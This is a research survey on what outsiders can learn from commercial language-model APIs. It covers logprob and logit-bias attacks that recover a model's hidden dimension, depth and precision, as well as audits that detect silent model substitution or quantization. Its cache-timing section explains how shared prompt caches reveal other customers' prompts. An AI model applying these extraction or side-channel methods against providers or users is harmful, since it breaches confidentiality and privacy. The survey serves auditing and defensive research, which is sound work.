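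In 2024, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in ways similar to those in the table. OpenAI had made a similar change in 2023, when it stopped customers from getting logprobs for the words of their own prompts. Its 2024 response appeared to still allow a slower attack that used only logit bias. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that, for a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, collecting the necessary outputs would cost about $500 with logprobs and $16,000 without them. A more efficient method from Carlini and colleagues reduced the difference to about tenfold.

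Hiding logprobs while keeping logit bias is therefore a fairly weak defence of a model's design. In *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, Chen and Gong (2026) show on open models that rounding can make logit bias alone more revealing than researchers had thought, and they propose a fix that lets customers keep using it. Removing logit bias is much more effective. A method published in 2026 works without it, but achieves only an approximate version of the original attack and costs far more.

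### What still leaks

Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduced that method, NightVision, in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*. They assume an API that has no logit bias and returns only the logprob of the token chosen at each step. They also measure the time to first token.

The estimate of the hidden dimension still relies on rank. Because a model chooses its tokens partly at random, repeating a prompt many times reveals the logprobs of many different tokens. After enough repetitions of enough prompts, some tokens have appeared in answers to nearly all of them. The logprobs of those tokens form a table with no gaps, whose rank depends on the hidden dimension. The table's singular values decline gradually instead of dropping sharply, so the researchers have to judge where the real signal ends and the rounding errors begin.

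Timing gives an estimate of the model's depth, meaning its number of layers. When a prompt is very long, the model spends most of its time comparing each token with all the earlier ones. Doubling the length of the prompt then takes about four times as long. The time also increases with the number of layers L and the hidden dimension d, so for a prompt of ℓ tokens the delay is roughly:

T ≈ βLℓ²d + α

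The constants α and β depend on the hardware and software. Ellis and colleagues estimate them from open models of known design and then solve for L. To get the number of parameters, they assume that the rest of the model looks like LLaMA.

They tested NightVision on 32 open models with between 135 million and 30 billion parameters. The average error depends a great deal on which models they included and how much they already knew:

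| Setting | Hidden dimension | Depth | Number of parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 32 models | 23% | — | — |
| Mixture-of-experts models only | 9% | — | — |
| Models with at least 3 billion parameters, using the true hidden dimension | — | About 53% | About 53% |
| Models from 4 to 30 billion parameters, estimating everything | About 40% | About 25% | About 65% |

The last row is closest to an outsider's situation, because an outsider wouldn't be given the true hidden dimension. The depth estimates were better there than in the row above, even though the researchers had less information. The two rows cover different models, and results varied widely between models, so these averages are only a rough guide. For models below 3 billion parameters, the errors in depth and parameter count were often over 100%.

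NightVision found the hidden dimension exactly in four of the 32 models and came within 10% in 12. Its failures suggest that large models would be hard to measure. Llama 3.1 8B has a hidden dimension of 4,096, but even with the largest budget the search settled on a range of 1,655 to 3,077. Ellis and colleagues think they had collected too few samples. No model in the test had a dimension above 4,096, and a larger dimension would require even more samples.

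They also ran all the models themselves rather than testing a commercial service. Their timings came from a machine that handled one request at a time, whereas a commercial server handles many customers at once and may reuse stored computation. Switching between two kinds of Nvidia chip made little difference to the errors. But the Qwen 3.5 family did not fit the usual timing formula, because some of its layers do not compare every token with every other. An outsider who did not know about a design choice like this would estimate the model's depth incorrectly.

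NightVision used 12 to 190 times as many tokens as the earlier attack needed for the same model. The median total was about 400 billion tokens, which would cost $400,000 at an illustrative price of a dollar per million. Almost all of the tokens are used to find the hidden dimension. The timing measurements take only 10 million tokens, or $10 at the same price, and using more hardly improves the results for larger models.

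A small set of ordinary logprobs can also reveal how precisely a model stores its logits, as Zhang, Rando and colleagues showed in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference. Companies often use 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones to save memory and time. A 16-bit format can represent fewer values, with wider gaps between them. In BF16, a common 16-bit format, the gap between neighbouring values near 1 is about 0.008, compared with about 0.0000001 in the usual 32-bit format.

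Converting logits to logprobs hides these gaps by subtracting the same constant from every logit, so adding that constant back reveals them. In the "The sky is" example, adding 2.41 to the logprobs −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41 gives the whole numbers 2, 1 and 0. Zhang and colleagues search for a constant that moves all 20 logprobs back onto the values that a coarse format allows. A wrong format is very unlikely to fit by accident, though two similar 8-bit formats are harder to tell apart. If a model uses BF16, the chance that all 20 values would also fit an 8-bit format is around 1 in 10³⁰.

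Zhang and colleagues concluded that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used 32-bit logits, that OpenAI had moved to BF16 by GPT-4o, and that Gemini 2.0 used 32 bits. For each model, at least 97 of 100 prompts gave the same answer, but the companies have not confirmed the results, and the rest of the model may use a different precision from the logits. A finding of 32 bits is also less certain than a finding of 16, because any extra calculation on 16-bit logits could make them look like 32-bit ones. Zhang and colleagues consider this a minor leak. It could show a customer that a provider had switched to lower-precision arithmetic without saying so, but adding a little random noise to the logprobs would block it completely.

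Outsiders can estimate a model's size even if the API returns only text. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, does this by testing how many obscure facts a model has stored. A model can't work out the year a little-known museum opened the way it can work out a sum, so it must have stored the date. Earlier research suggests that models can store only about two to four bits of factual information per parameter. Li wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. Some ask for founding years, and others ask for a rarely cited computer scientist's field and a real piece of their work.

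Across 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, the share of correct answers rose steadily with the logarithm of model size. Li then predicted each model's size using data from the others. Half the predictions were within a factor of about 1.5 of the true size, and 86% were within a factor of three. For a new model, the 90% prediction interval runs from about a third of the estimate to about three times the estimate, so an estimate of 300 billion parameters has an interval of roughly 100 billion to 900 billion.

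Li checked 100 open models by release date and found no clear sign that newer models store facts more efficiently, which would make them look larger than they are, although models of a given size have become much better at reasoning. A company with unusually good private data could also have trained a model that stores more facts than its size suggests, and this is harder to rule out. Estimates are likely to be too low for models with strict safety training, which sometimes refuse to answer questions about people even when they have stored the answer, so Li treats those estimates as lower bounds. For mixture-of-experts models, the number of facts stored follows the total number of parameters more closely than the number used for each token.

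Estimates based on a service's speed and price have a smaller margin of error, according to Li, but they depend on guesses about the provider's hardware. Li's questions avoid those guesses. Even at 1,000 tokens per question, the whole test would cost only $1.40 at the price used above for NightVision.

### Which current models return logprobs

In late November 2026, OpenAI's API reference still described both logprobs and logit bias, with a warning that newer reasoning models may not support every setting. GPT-6 Astra, for example, offers no logprobs because it always reasons.

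Logit bias is also unavailable on at least some reasoning models. In 2025, Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, listed both logprobs and logit bias as unsupported with them. But a developer who tried gpt-5-chat-latest reported in *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, that it accepted logit bias but not logprobs. Carlini and colleagues suggested a similar arrangement, in which customers can use either setting but not both.

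Developers reported mixed results in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, depending partly on how many logprobs they requested. One developer got up to five per position from GPT-5.1, but requests for more than one failed on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Another developer later got 20 from GPT-5.4 but a server error from its smaller version. Some GPT-5 series models rejected the request with a message that reasoning models do not support logprobs. The server errors look more like faults than a deliberate policy, but either way developers could not rely on the feature.

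The article that O'Reilly republished says that Google returns the top 20 logprobs and that OpenAI returns none for its GPT-5 models. The forum tests contradict the claim about OpenAI, and the claim about Google was true of Gemini 2.0 but not of the 3.X models. Zhang and colleagues say that no current frontier model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic exposes logprobs. That fits the documentation for GPT-6 Astra better than it fits the smaller and older models.

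Ellis and colleagues describe one logprob per token as the minimum that modern APIs provide, but the strongest commercial models now provide none. NightVision therefore cannot estimate these models' hidden dimension, which it needs to estimate their depth and size. Outsiders have to estimate size from text, prices and response times.

### Whether the higher cost deters rivals or auditors

Restricting the APIs worked if the aim was to keep a model's hidden dimension secret. In early 2024, an outsider could find it exactly for $1 to $800. Where an API still returns one logprob per token, NightVision might cost $400,000 and give an estimate that is off by about a quarter on average.

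On cost and volume alone, the restrictions are harder on auditors than on rival companies. A large AI company could easily afford $400,000, while a university group or a small non-profit usually could not. NightVision's largest runs also involved about 20 billion requests, which would take nearly eight months at 1,000 a second, and a provider would probably notice. A rival willing to use fake accounts could spread the requests out, which an auditor working openly under one name could not do.

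But a rival has little reason to spend the money, since the hidden dimension has no obvious practical use. Carlini and colleagues left open whether attacks like theirs add anything to the threat from distillation. A competitor can get a rough idea of a model's size from Li's questions for a few dollars, and would do better to spend $400,000 on collecting the model's answers if it wants the model's abilities.

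Providers could reply that stronger attacks might have followed the one in 2024. That attack recovered real parameters, and Carlini and colleagues suggested how later researchers might remove the remaining ambiguity, although the calculation could be too hard to carry out. A company can reasonably close a leak like this before anyone finds out how much it could expose. This is a good argument against offering logit bias and logprobs together, since the cheap attack needed both.

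It is a much weaker argument for withdrawing logprobs altogether. Auditors mostly want logprobs for other purposes, such as noticing when a model has changed, and they can't get them once a provider stops returning them, however much they spend.

For NightVision, Ellis and colleagues assumed an API that returns one logprob per token and has no logit bias. A provider that removed logit bias but kept logprobs in this form would risk letting someone with several hundred thousand dollars roughly estimate its model's width.

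## Can outsiders tell which model is being served?

Auditors want logprobs mainly to check whether a provider is still serving the model it advertises. A provider can replace a model with a cheaper one, compress it, retrain it or change the hidden instructions that go with every prompt. Customers may notice only slightly different answers. Some changes are accidents. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers in 2025. The bugs went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. That year, xAI's chatbot Grok also ran on X with altered hidden instructions on three occasions.

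### False alarms and missed substitutions

Cai and colleagues state the problem as a statistical test. A model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so one answer proves little. The auditor has to compare distributions, meaning how likely each possible answer y is for a given prompt x. The starting assumption, or null hypothesis, is that the provider is honest:

P_actual(y | x) = P_advertised(y | x) for every prompt x

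An auditor can assume that an endpoint serves the advertised model, then reject that assumption if the endpoint's answers would be very unlikely to come from that model. The same test can compare the endpoint's current answers with its earlier ones to show whether the model has changed.

Such a test can go wrong in two ways. Its false-alarm rate is the share of honest endpoints that it flags, and its power is the share of dishonest endpoints that it catches. Suppose the advertised model gives an odd-looking answer 2% of the time and a cheaper model does so half the time. A provider secretly sends 10% of requests to the cheaper model, which raises the overall share of odd answers to 6.8%. An auditor who sends 200 prompts could choose either of these rules:

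| Rule | False-alarm rate | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Flag the endpoint if 8 or more answers look odd | 4.9% | 97% |
| Flag the endpoint if 11 or more answers look odd | 0.3% | 81% |

If few providers cheat, even a 5% false-alarm rate can mean that most flagged endpoints are false alarms. If providers were cheating on 20 out of 1,000 endpoints, the first rule would flag about 19 of those, along with about 48 of the others.

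### What a change in the last layer can show

The image test from Finlayson and colleagues can distinguish several kinds of update, depending on whether a model's logits, its image or both have changed:

| Logits | Image | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | No update |
| Changed | Same | New hidden instructions, or retraining that left the last layer alone |
| Changed | Changed in only a few directions | A LoRA update |
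| Changed | Changed throughout | Full fine-tuning |

LoRA is a low-compute kind of fine-tuning that adds a small correction to a model's tables of numbers. In the last layer, the table W becomes W + AB, where A and B are much thinner tables with far fewer numbers to train. Finlayson and colleagues thought an auditor might be able to recognise such a correction from the model's outputs, but they left the search for an efficient method to others.

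A match in this test shows a shared last layer, but slight fine-tuning is enough to prevent a match. This is a serious weakness for a developer trying to prove that someone has copied a model, but it matters less to a customer who only wants to know whether a model has changed.

A bigger problem today is that the test needs complete lists of logits. Auditors could reconstruct those lists only with the logit bias setting, and Ellis and colleagues report that most commercial providers no longer offer it.

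### Tracking a few logprobs over time

Logprob tracking, the cheap monitoring test from Chauvin and colleagues, needs only a few logprobs for a single token of output. The auditor sends the same very short prompt several times. The logprobs vary slightly between identical requests, because a server processes many customers' requests together and may use different chips each time. The method therefore compares averages. In the "The sky is" example, ten requests in each of two weeks might give these results:

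| Token | Average logprob, first week | Average logprob, second week | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| blue | −0.41 | −0.45 | 0.04 |
| grey | −1.41 | −1.35 | 0.06 |
| green | −2.41 | −2.30 | 0.11 |

The average difference is 0.07. To check whether noise could explain it, the auditor pools all 20 responses, splits them at random into two groups of ten and recalculates the difference. The auditor repeats this many times and counts how often the difference is 0.07 or more. If that happens in only two of 1,000 splits, the model has probably changed.

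Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange to measure how small a change they could detect. It consists of 58 altered versions of a model, each made by fine-tuning the model for between 1 and 512 steps, deleting some of its parameters or adding random noise to them. They applied it to five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and compared logprob tracking with two tests that use only text. One used the model's answers to 100 multiple-choice algebra questions, and the other, Model Equality Testing, compared whole passages of output.

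| Method | AUC | Yearly cost of testing one endpoint every hour |
|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The AUC is the probability that a method gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. The costs are based on GPT-4.1's prices.

Logprob tracking was by far the cheapest method. Its overall lead over the algebra questions could be chance, since the confidence intervals overlap, but it was much better at detecting the smallest changes. It could reliably detect the deletion of about one parameter in 1,000, compared with about one in 16 for the algebra questions and half for Model Equality Testing. All three methods were poor at detecting LoRA fine-tuning, probably because it changes a model so little. In one small model, a LoRA step moved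 the parameters about 3,000 times less than an ordinary step. TinyChange includes no quantized models, a significant gap because quantization is an obvious way for a provider to save money.

The researchers then monitored 189 commercial endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, or a little under one per endpoint per year. All but three affected open models, whose users might expect more stability. They found none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

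No provider confirmed any of these changes. Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Fireworks AI and xAI did not reply. The researchers counted a change only if it was at least 12 standard deviations above an endpoint's usual variation, so they probably missed some small ones.

Logprob tracking also works only if providers choose to return logprobs. In 2025, only 164 (23%) of the 710 endpoints that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter returned them. Providers can also make the method more expensive. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API.

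### Detecting changes from text alone

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* describes a later method, B3IT, that needs only text. It uses prompts for which the model scores two tokens almost equally as the start of its answer. Chauvin and colleagues call these border inputs.

The method works best at a low temperature. The model divides every logit by the temperature T before converting it to a probability, so a low temperature magnifies small differences. Suppose two tokens are tied and a tiny update raises the logit of one by 0.01. At T = 1, that token's probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, and an auditor would need a huge number of requests to notice. At T = 0.001, the gap between the logits becomes 10 and the probability rises to 99.995%, so the auditor sees that an answer that used to vary is now almost always the same.

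Rounding and server noise make exact ties fairly common, though in theory they should almost never happen. Chauvin and colleagues searched 131 endpoints, covering 78 models and 34 providers, and found border inputs for 78% of the endpoints. They chose mostly cheap endpoints, so the figure may not apply to the most expensive models.

On a larger version of TinyChange with nine models, B3IT cost $2.20 a year and reached an AUC of 0.9, close to the performance of logprob tracking. Model Equality Testing reached 0.61 at the same cost and 0.88 at $67 a year. B3IT's AUC was still 0.87 when the change was a single step of fine-tuning.

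The researchers also monitored 53 commercial endpoints for 23 days and saw eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. A customer who missed the notice would have kept requesting the old model by name while getting answers from the new one.

B3IT works only if the tester can set the temperature and see the first token the model produces. The researchers could not use it on two endpoints that hid the reasoning trace. It is therefore unlikely to work well on GPT-6 Astra, which hides its trace, or on newer Claude models, which have a fixed temperature.

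### Comparing answers with a trusted copy

Tracking changes cannot show that a provider served the right model on the first day. To check that, an auditor needs to compare the provider's answers with answers known to come from the advertised model, which usually means running a copy of it.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare two collections of answers using a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

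MMD² = (average match within A) + (average match within B) − 2 × (average match between A and B)

In the version that Cai and colleagues tested, the match between two answers is the number of positions where they have the same token. Suppose two answers from the same source match at 12 positions on average. If answers from A and B also match at 12 on average, the result is 12 + 12 − 24 = 0, and the sources look identical. If they match at only 9, the result is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6.

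Cai and colleagues found that this test often failed to detect a quantized, or compressed, version of a model. For smaller models, its power was below 0.2 and usually close to 0.05, the false-alarm rate they had allowed. It did better on larger models, but a provider could evade it by using the quantized version for only some answers. When that version wrote a fifth of the answers, the test flagged the provider no more often than it would have flagged an honest one.

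Other simple checks also failed:

- Models asked to identify themselves usually gave only their family and developer, and a hidden instruction to claim to be Llama misled the test.
- Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and its quantized version scored 77.8%.
- With random sampling turned off, answers from commercial services still never exactly matched those from local copies across 100 prompts.

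Logprobs gave a much stronger signal, and Cai and colleagues consider them sensitive enough to detect quantization. However, the auditor must also run the genuine model and allow for small differences between machines.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) presents a text test that avoids obvious audit patterns, which makes it harder for a provider to treat the auditor's requests differently. For each prompt, the test takes one answer from the API and typically 100 from a local copy of the model, then scores each answer by how highly the local model ranks its tokens (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025, *DiFR*). If the two models are the same, the API answer's score is equally likely to fall anywhere among the local scores.

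Honest providers can fail tests like these because they serve the same model with different settings. They choose different temperatures, discourage repeated words or add hidden instructions, usually without documenting it. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests whether an endpoint's answers fit any of a range of legitimate settings.

Their method uses a local copy of the claimed model to measure how surprising each token is. A token's surprisal is its logprob with the minus sign removed, so an unlikely token has a high surprisal. Some passages are naturally less predictable than others, so the method subtracts the surprisal expected at each position and scales the total by its expected spread:

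z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

Here sₜ is the surprisal of token t, Hₜ is its expected value and σₜ² is its variance. Answers from the claimed model should have scores around zero, and few should exceed 3.

The auditor first finds the temperature at which the whole batch of answers looks most typical. This removes much of the variation between honest providers, because their settings tend to affect every answer. If a substitute model writes one answer in ten, a few answers will look very unusual, and the auditor counts those with a score above 3. To set a limit for this count, the auditor runs the genuine model under 16 to 19 plausible settings and uses the most lenient resulting threshold.

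Mei and colleagues tested 26 endpoints that they classed as honest, serving either Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B-it. They also collected answers from six possible substitutes, for a total of 143,955 responses. With 200 requests per audit, the false-alarm rate was at most 0.069 at every honest endpoint. When a substitute wrote 10% of the answers, the audit's power (its probability of detecting the substitution) was at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 settings, with a median of 0.99. An audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took a few minutes of computing on one GPU.

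These are good results for a text test, but the researchers created the dishonest endpoints themselves by mixing real answers from substitutes with answers from a local copy. The three weak results all involved Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of one of the claimed models. In one setting, power never exceeded 0.07, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers substituted. A provider could therefore keep serving an old release to some customers with little risk of detection.

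API-TAIL is also a poor test for compression, partly because Mei and colleagues include compressed versions among the legitimate settings. Endpoints using 4-bit numbers passed the test on short answers. A customer who had paid for full precision would not learn from the test that the provider had quantized the model.

When Mei and colleagues adjusted Model Equality Testing and the rank-based test to tolerate the same honest variation, neither had any power to detect 10% substitution in the main short-answer experiments. The researchers used adapted versions of both tests, so the originals may do better when an auditor knows the provider's settings.

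### Closed models have no trusted copy

| Method | What it needs from the API | Does it need a trusted copy? | Use on a closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | A few logprobs | No | Detecting changes, if the API returns logprobs |
| B3IT | Text, a low temperature and a visible first token | No | Detecting changes, if the API allows these settings |
| Model Equality Testing | Text | Answers from a trusted source | Comparing two endpoints or two dates |
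| Rank-based test | Text | Yes | None |
| API-TAIL | Text | Yes | None |
| Direct comparison of logprobs | Logprobs | Yes | None |

Outsiders cannot run their own copy of GPT-6 Astra or Claude. A customer who buys a closed model through another company, such as Microsoft, can compare its answers with those from the developer's own API, but has no independent way to check the developer. If the developer tested one version before launch and sold a compressed one from the first day, tracking the model's answers over time would show no change.

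### Signatures that are hard to forge

A developer could address this by giving a trusted third party enough information to recognise the model. The model's image is a poor choice for this, because anyone who collects enough full outputs can work out the image and forge outputs that fit it.

*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) proposes a stricter signature. Almost all current models rescale the hidden vector to a standard length just before the last layer. In two dimensions, arrows of equal length from the same starting point end on a circle, and when the last layer multiplies them by W, it stretches that circle into an ellipse. Real models have thousands of dimensions, and their logits lie on a high-dimensional ellipse that is different for each model.

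Finlayson and colleagues altered outputs from four open models to fit one another's images. Even then, each output was closer to its own model's ellipse than to any other by several orders of magnitude. The only known way to forge the signature is to work out the ellipse first, and the time this takes grows with the sixth power of the hidden dimension. The researchers did this for a model with a hidden dimension of 64 but considered it infeasible for commercial models. They could not rule out that someone will find a faster method.

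A third party could check an output without seeing the prompt or the rest of the model. But the check needs thousands of logprobs from a single step, which providers are unlikely to start returning.

*Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, 2026) identifies a model using only the order of its tokens, from most to least likely. The four-token model from the previous section shows why this can work. The logit of A is always halfway between those of C and D, so no prompt can make A the most likely token. Only 8 of the 24 orderings of the four tokens can occur. A real model can produce only a far smaller share of the orderings of its tokens, and a different model will almost certainly allow different ones.

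Finlayson and colleagues prove that building another last layer that allows the same rankings is at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast solution. The signature is also very sensitive to changes in the model's parameters. One training step changed no parameter of a small Pythia model by more than about 0.0001, yet the altered model could not have produced any of 100 complete rankings from the original.

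A complete ranking of tokens reveals roughly what the last layer contains, but a shorter one can identify the model without revealing the layer. Rankings are therefore a promising compromise between secrecy and scrutiny, though they would require a new kind of API. One test needed the top 2,481 tokens to tell the open model Olmo 3 8B from its chat version, whereas APIs that return logprobs usually stop at 20. The provider would also have to let someone check the rankings against its real last layer. Even then, a valid signature on an auditor's request would not show which model had answered other users.

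### Checking a model's confidence through logit bias

Some customers also want to check a model's calibration, which is easy with logprobs. Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries*, give the latest account of the logit-bias method, which they first published as *Single-Query Black-Box Calibration Auditing via Logit Bias*.

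Suppose a model can answer only "yes" or "no". If it gives "yes" a probability of 80%, the logit of "yes" is higher than that of "no" by ln(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.39. An auditor can lower the logit of "yes" by 1.39 and see whether the model still answers "yes". If it does, the original probability was at least 80%. By using different thresholds for different questions, the auditor can estimate the model's calibration over a whole test without working out the probability of any single answer.

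Plaud and colleagues tried this on four open models with about 7 to 9 billion parameters, hiding the probabilities to imitate a restricted API. They used the results to choose a temperature that would make each model's confidence more accurate. With one request per question, they got over 98% of the improvement possible with full probabilities. Matching that by reconstructing the probabilities took five or six requests per question.

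Measuring the calibration error itself is harder. The paper's theoretical bounds suggest that reducing the squared error tenfold takes about 300 times as many questions, versus about 30 times as many when the probabilities are visible. The method also works only for questions with two possible answers, and only if the provider still offers logit bias.

### How much detection is lost without logprobs

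For open models, changes are only a little harder to notice without logprobs. Monitoring an endpoint with B3IT costs about $2 a year more than logprob tracking, which would deter almost no one. B3IT may also work on more endpoints, although the coverage figures for the two methods come from different samples. API-TAIL can catch most swaps between clearly different models if the auditor can run the claimed model.

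Losing the ability to detect compression is more serious. An auditor with logprobs and a genuine copy of the model has a good chance of detecting quantization, but none of the text tests here does so reliably. B3IT might detect a provider's switch to a quantized version, but not a quantized version used from the start. Quantization saves the provider money on every request, which gives it a strong incentive to quantize quietly.

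Auditors have the fewest ways to check closed reasoning models. They have no genuine copy to run, and hidden traces or fixed temperatures rule out the cheap text method. They can still compare large samples of answers from month to month, but this misses small changes and costs more, especially when every answer includes reasoning tokens. Restoring logprobs for the visible answer would help, but less than with older models, because each answer follows a hidden trace that can differ between identical requests. The logprobs would therefore vary even if the model had not changed.

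## Response times and shared prompt caches

Customers can time a model's responses even if the provider stops returning logprobs. When customers share a prompt cache, those timings are useful to both snoopers and auditors.

### Why a shared cache reveals other people's prompts

A prompt cache stores intermediate results called key-value (KV) states, and reusing them can save a lot of time. When Gu and colleagues sent the same prompt to an OpenAI model 25 times, most responses took about 0.08 to 0.13 seconds on OpenAI's servers, but six took less than 0.04.

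If a provider shares its prompt cache among customers, an unusually fast response to a text suggests that someone else sent it recently. *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) points out that a stranger could use this to confirm that a leaked copy of a company's confidential chatbot instructions is genuine, or that somebody is working on a particular document. The fast response does not identify the sender, although the stranger might guess who it was if only a few customers share the cache. The stranger also has to send the text before the stored entry expires.

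A short question sent on its own is safe from this, because providers cache only long prompt openings. The minimum is 1,024 tokens for GPT-5.6 and later models, according to OpenAI's current guide to prompt caching.

### The 2024 audit

Gu and colleagues tested the null hypothesis that a provider does not cache prompts. They collected 250 response times for prompts with an opening that an account had already sent, and another 250 for new, random prompts. A cache should make the first set faster, but without one, both sets of times would come from the same distribution. They took the measurements in random order so that a busy period on the server would not affect only one set.

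They compared the sets with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

K = the largest value of F_repeat(t) − F_new(t) at any time t

F(t) is the share of responses that have arrived by time t. Suppose 60% of the responses to repeated prompts arrive within 0.3 seconds, compared with 20% of the responses to new ones. If this is the widest gap, K is 0.4. With n response times in each set, the probability of a gap at least this large by chance is roughly e^(−nK²), which here is about 4 in 10¹⁸.

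Gu and colleagues reported caching only if this probability was below 10⁻⁸. With 250 response times in each set, that requires a gap of about 27 percentage points. The threshold is far stricter than the 5% false-alarm rate common in tests of model identity, so noise is very unlikely to explain any of their positive results. But a threshold this strict can miss caching that only slightly affects response times.

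They ran the test at four levels and moved on to the next only if they had found caching at the one before.

| Who sent the earlier prompt | What matched | Where they found caching |
|---|---|---|
| The same user | The whole prompt | 8 of 17 providers |
| The same user | The opening | The same 8 providers |
| Another user in the same organisation | The opening | All 3 providers where they could test this |
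| An unrelated user | The opening | 7 providers |

The seven providers that shared a cache between unrelated users in September and October 2024 were Microsoft Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks AI, Lepton AI, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. Anthropic shared its cache only within an organisation, as its documentation stated. OpenAI did the same for GPT-4o mini, but shared the cache of an embedding model, text-embedding-3-small, among all customers. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers that software can use to find similar texts.

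After Gu and colleagues reported their findings to the providers, at least five made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or updating their documentation. OpenAI fixed its embedding model before the paper came out. The largest tests of chat models cost $1.69 to $8.44 each, so a small organisation could afford an audit like this.

The audit could not rule out caching at the other nine providers. DeepSeek's API, for example, reported how many tokens came from its cache, but Gu and colleagues found no difference in its response times. The reported counts showed that DeepSeek kept each user's cache separate.

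### What the timings revealed about an OpenAI model

The timings also revealed information about the design of text-embedding-3-small, because a model's design determines whether the provider can reuse stored results for texts that share only an opening. In a decoder-only model, the usual design for chatbots, the results for the opening stay valid when the ending changes. In an encoder, each token's computation depends on the whole text, so changing the last word changes the results for the first, and the provider cannot reuse the stored ones.

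Gu and colleagues concluded that OpenAI's embedding model was decoder-only, which OpenAI had not disclosed, because the model responded faster to prompts that began like an earlier prompt but ended differently. They checked that the embedding changed along with the ending, so OpenAI was not returning a stored embedding for a similar prompt. The conclusion safely assumes that the model is a transformer, the standard architecture for language models.

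Embeddings that came back unusually fast also typically differed slightly from the normal ones, by about 0.0001 or less in each number. The researchers suggested that OpenAI might store cached results at lower precision, but they could not confirm it.

A customer can learn all this from a cache that nobody else uses. Separating customers' caches would therefore protect users' prompts but not this information about the model. Ellis and colleagues' method of estimating a model's depth from response times works without a cache.

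### Can a stranger read an unknown prompt?

Gu and colleagues tried to recover unknown prompts one token at a time and failed. They could not reliably detect a single extra cached token, and one wrong guess ruins every later step. An attacker also has difficulty repeating a measurement, because sending a guess can put it in the cache. The next response may then be fast whether or not anyone else sent the same text.

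Attacks work much better in a laboratory. In *Mirage*, Yan and Zhang (2026) ran three published attacks against models on their own server. One attack identified a hidden token from 467 candidates in 92.4% of cases on a model with 14 billion parameters, but in only 6.2% on one with 1.8 billion, where caching saved less time. The server handled one request at a time, which made the timings unusually clear.

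Sun and colleagues got further on a commercial service, where they recovered a sequence of eight words they had sent from another of their own accounts. Each word came from a known list of four, so there were 65,536 possible sequences. They used the service's reports of cached tokens rather than response times. In two attempts with eight choices for each word, some responses were inconsistent and the method stopped without an answer. They found no commercial service from which they could reliably extract arbitrary text.

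A stranger who already has a text can use response times to check whether someone else has sent it, but researchers have not shown that this method can reveal ordinary private conversations. The ability to check for known texts is still a good reason to stop sharing cached private text between customers, especially since attacks may improve.

### Resellers brought the sharing back

Later audits found that a provider's fixes may not protect people who reach its models through another company. In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in November and December 2025 and found that all three kept customers' caches separate when accessed directly. This is outside evidence that Fireworks had improved since 2024, although Fahey tested a different model.

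Fahey then sent requests to the same providers through OpenRouter and found cache sharing between OpenRouter customers at all three. OpenRouter was using its own account with each provider, so the provider treated all of OpenRouter's customers as one organisation. Fahey found no cache sharing when customers supplied their own API keys for the provider.

Groq reported cached tokens for every prompt that another OpenRouter customer had already sent, while OpenAI did so for only 4.8% of them. Response times revealed cache sharing at Fireworks but not at Groq or OpenAI. Fahey could not even use response times to detect OpenAI's caching of a customer's own prompts, although Gu and colleagues had done so with the same model, GPT-4o mini, a year earlier. An audit that finds no difference in response times is therefore weak evidence that a provider keeps caches separate.

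Sun and colleagues studied OpenRouter again in August 2026, using the reported counts. Of 28 popular closed models, they found cache sharing between accounts for 12 and no sharing for one. Their tests were inconclusive for 11, and they did not test the other four. The 12 models accounted for about a third of the tokens that customers sent to or received from the 28, but this doesn't mean a third of the traffic was exposed, because OpenRouter can send requests for the same model by different routes and the researchers tested only some of them.

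They also examined five open-source programs that companies use to run similar services. By default, none gave each customer a separate account with the provider. When two customers shared an account, all five programs let one detect the other's cached prompts at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

Resellers cannot always fix this by opening more accounts. OpenAI separates caches by organisation, and according to Sun and colleagues, a customer has to ask the company to create another organisation. Anthropic separates them by workspace, a subdivision of an organisation, but limits each organisation to 100 workspaces (*Workspaces*). A reseller with 1,000 customers and one Anthropic organisation would have to put ten or more customers in at least one workspace, unless customers used their own API keys.

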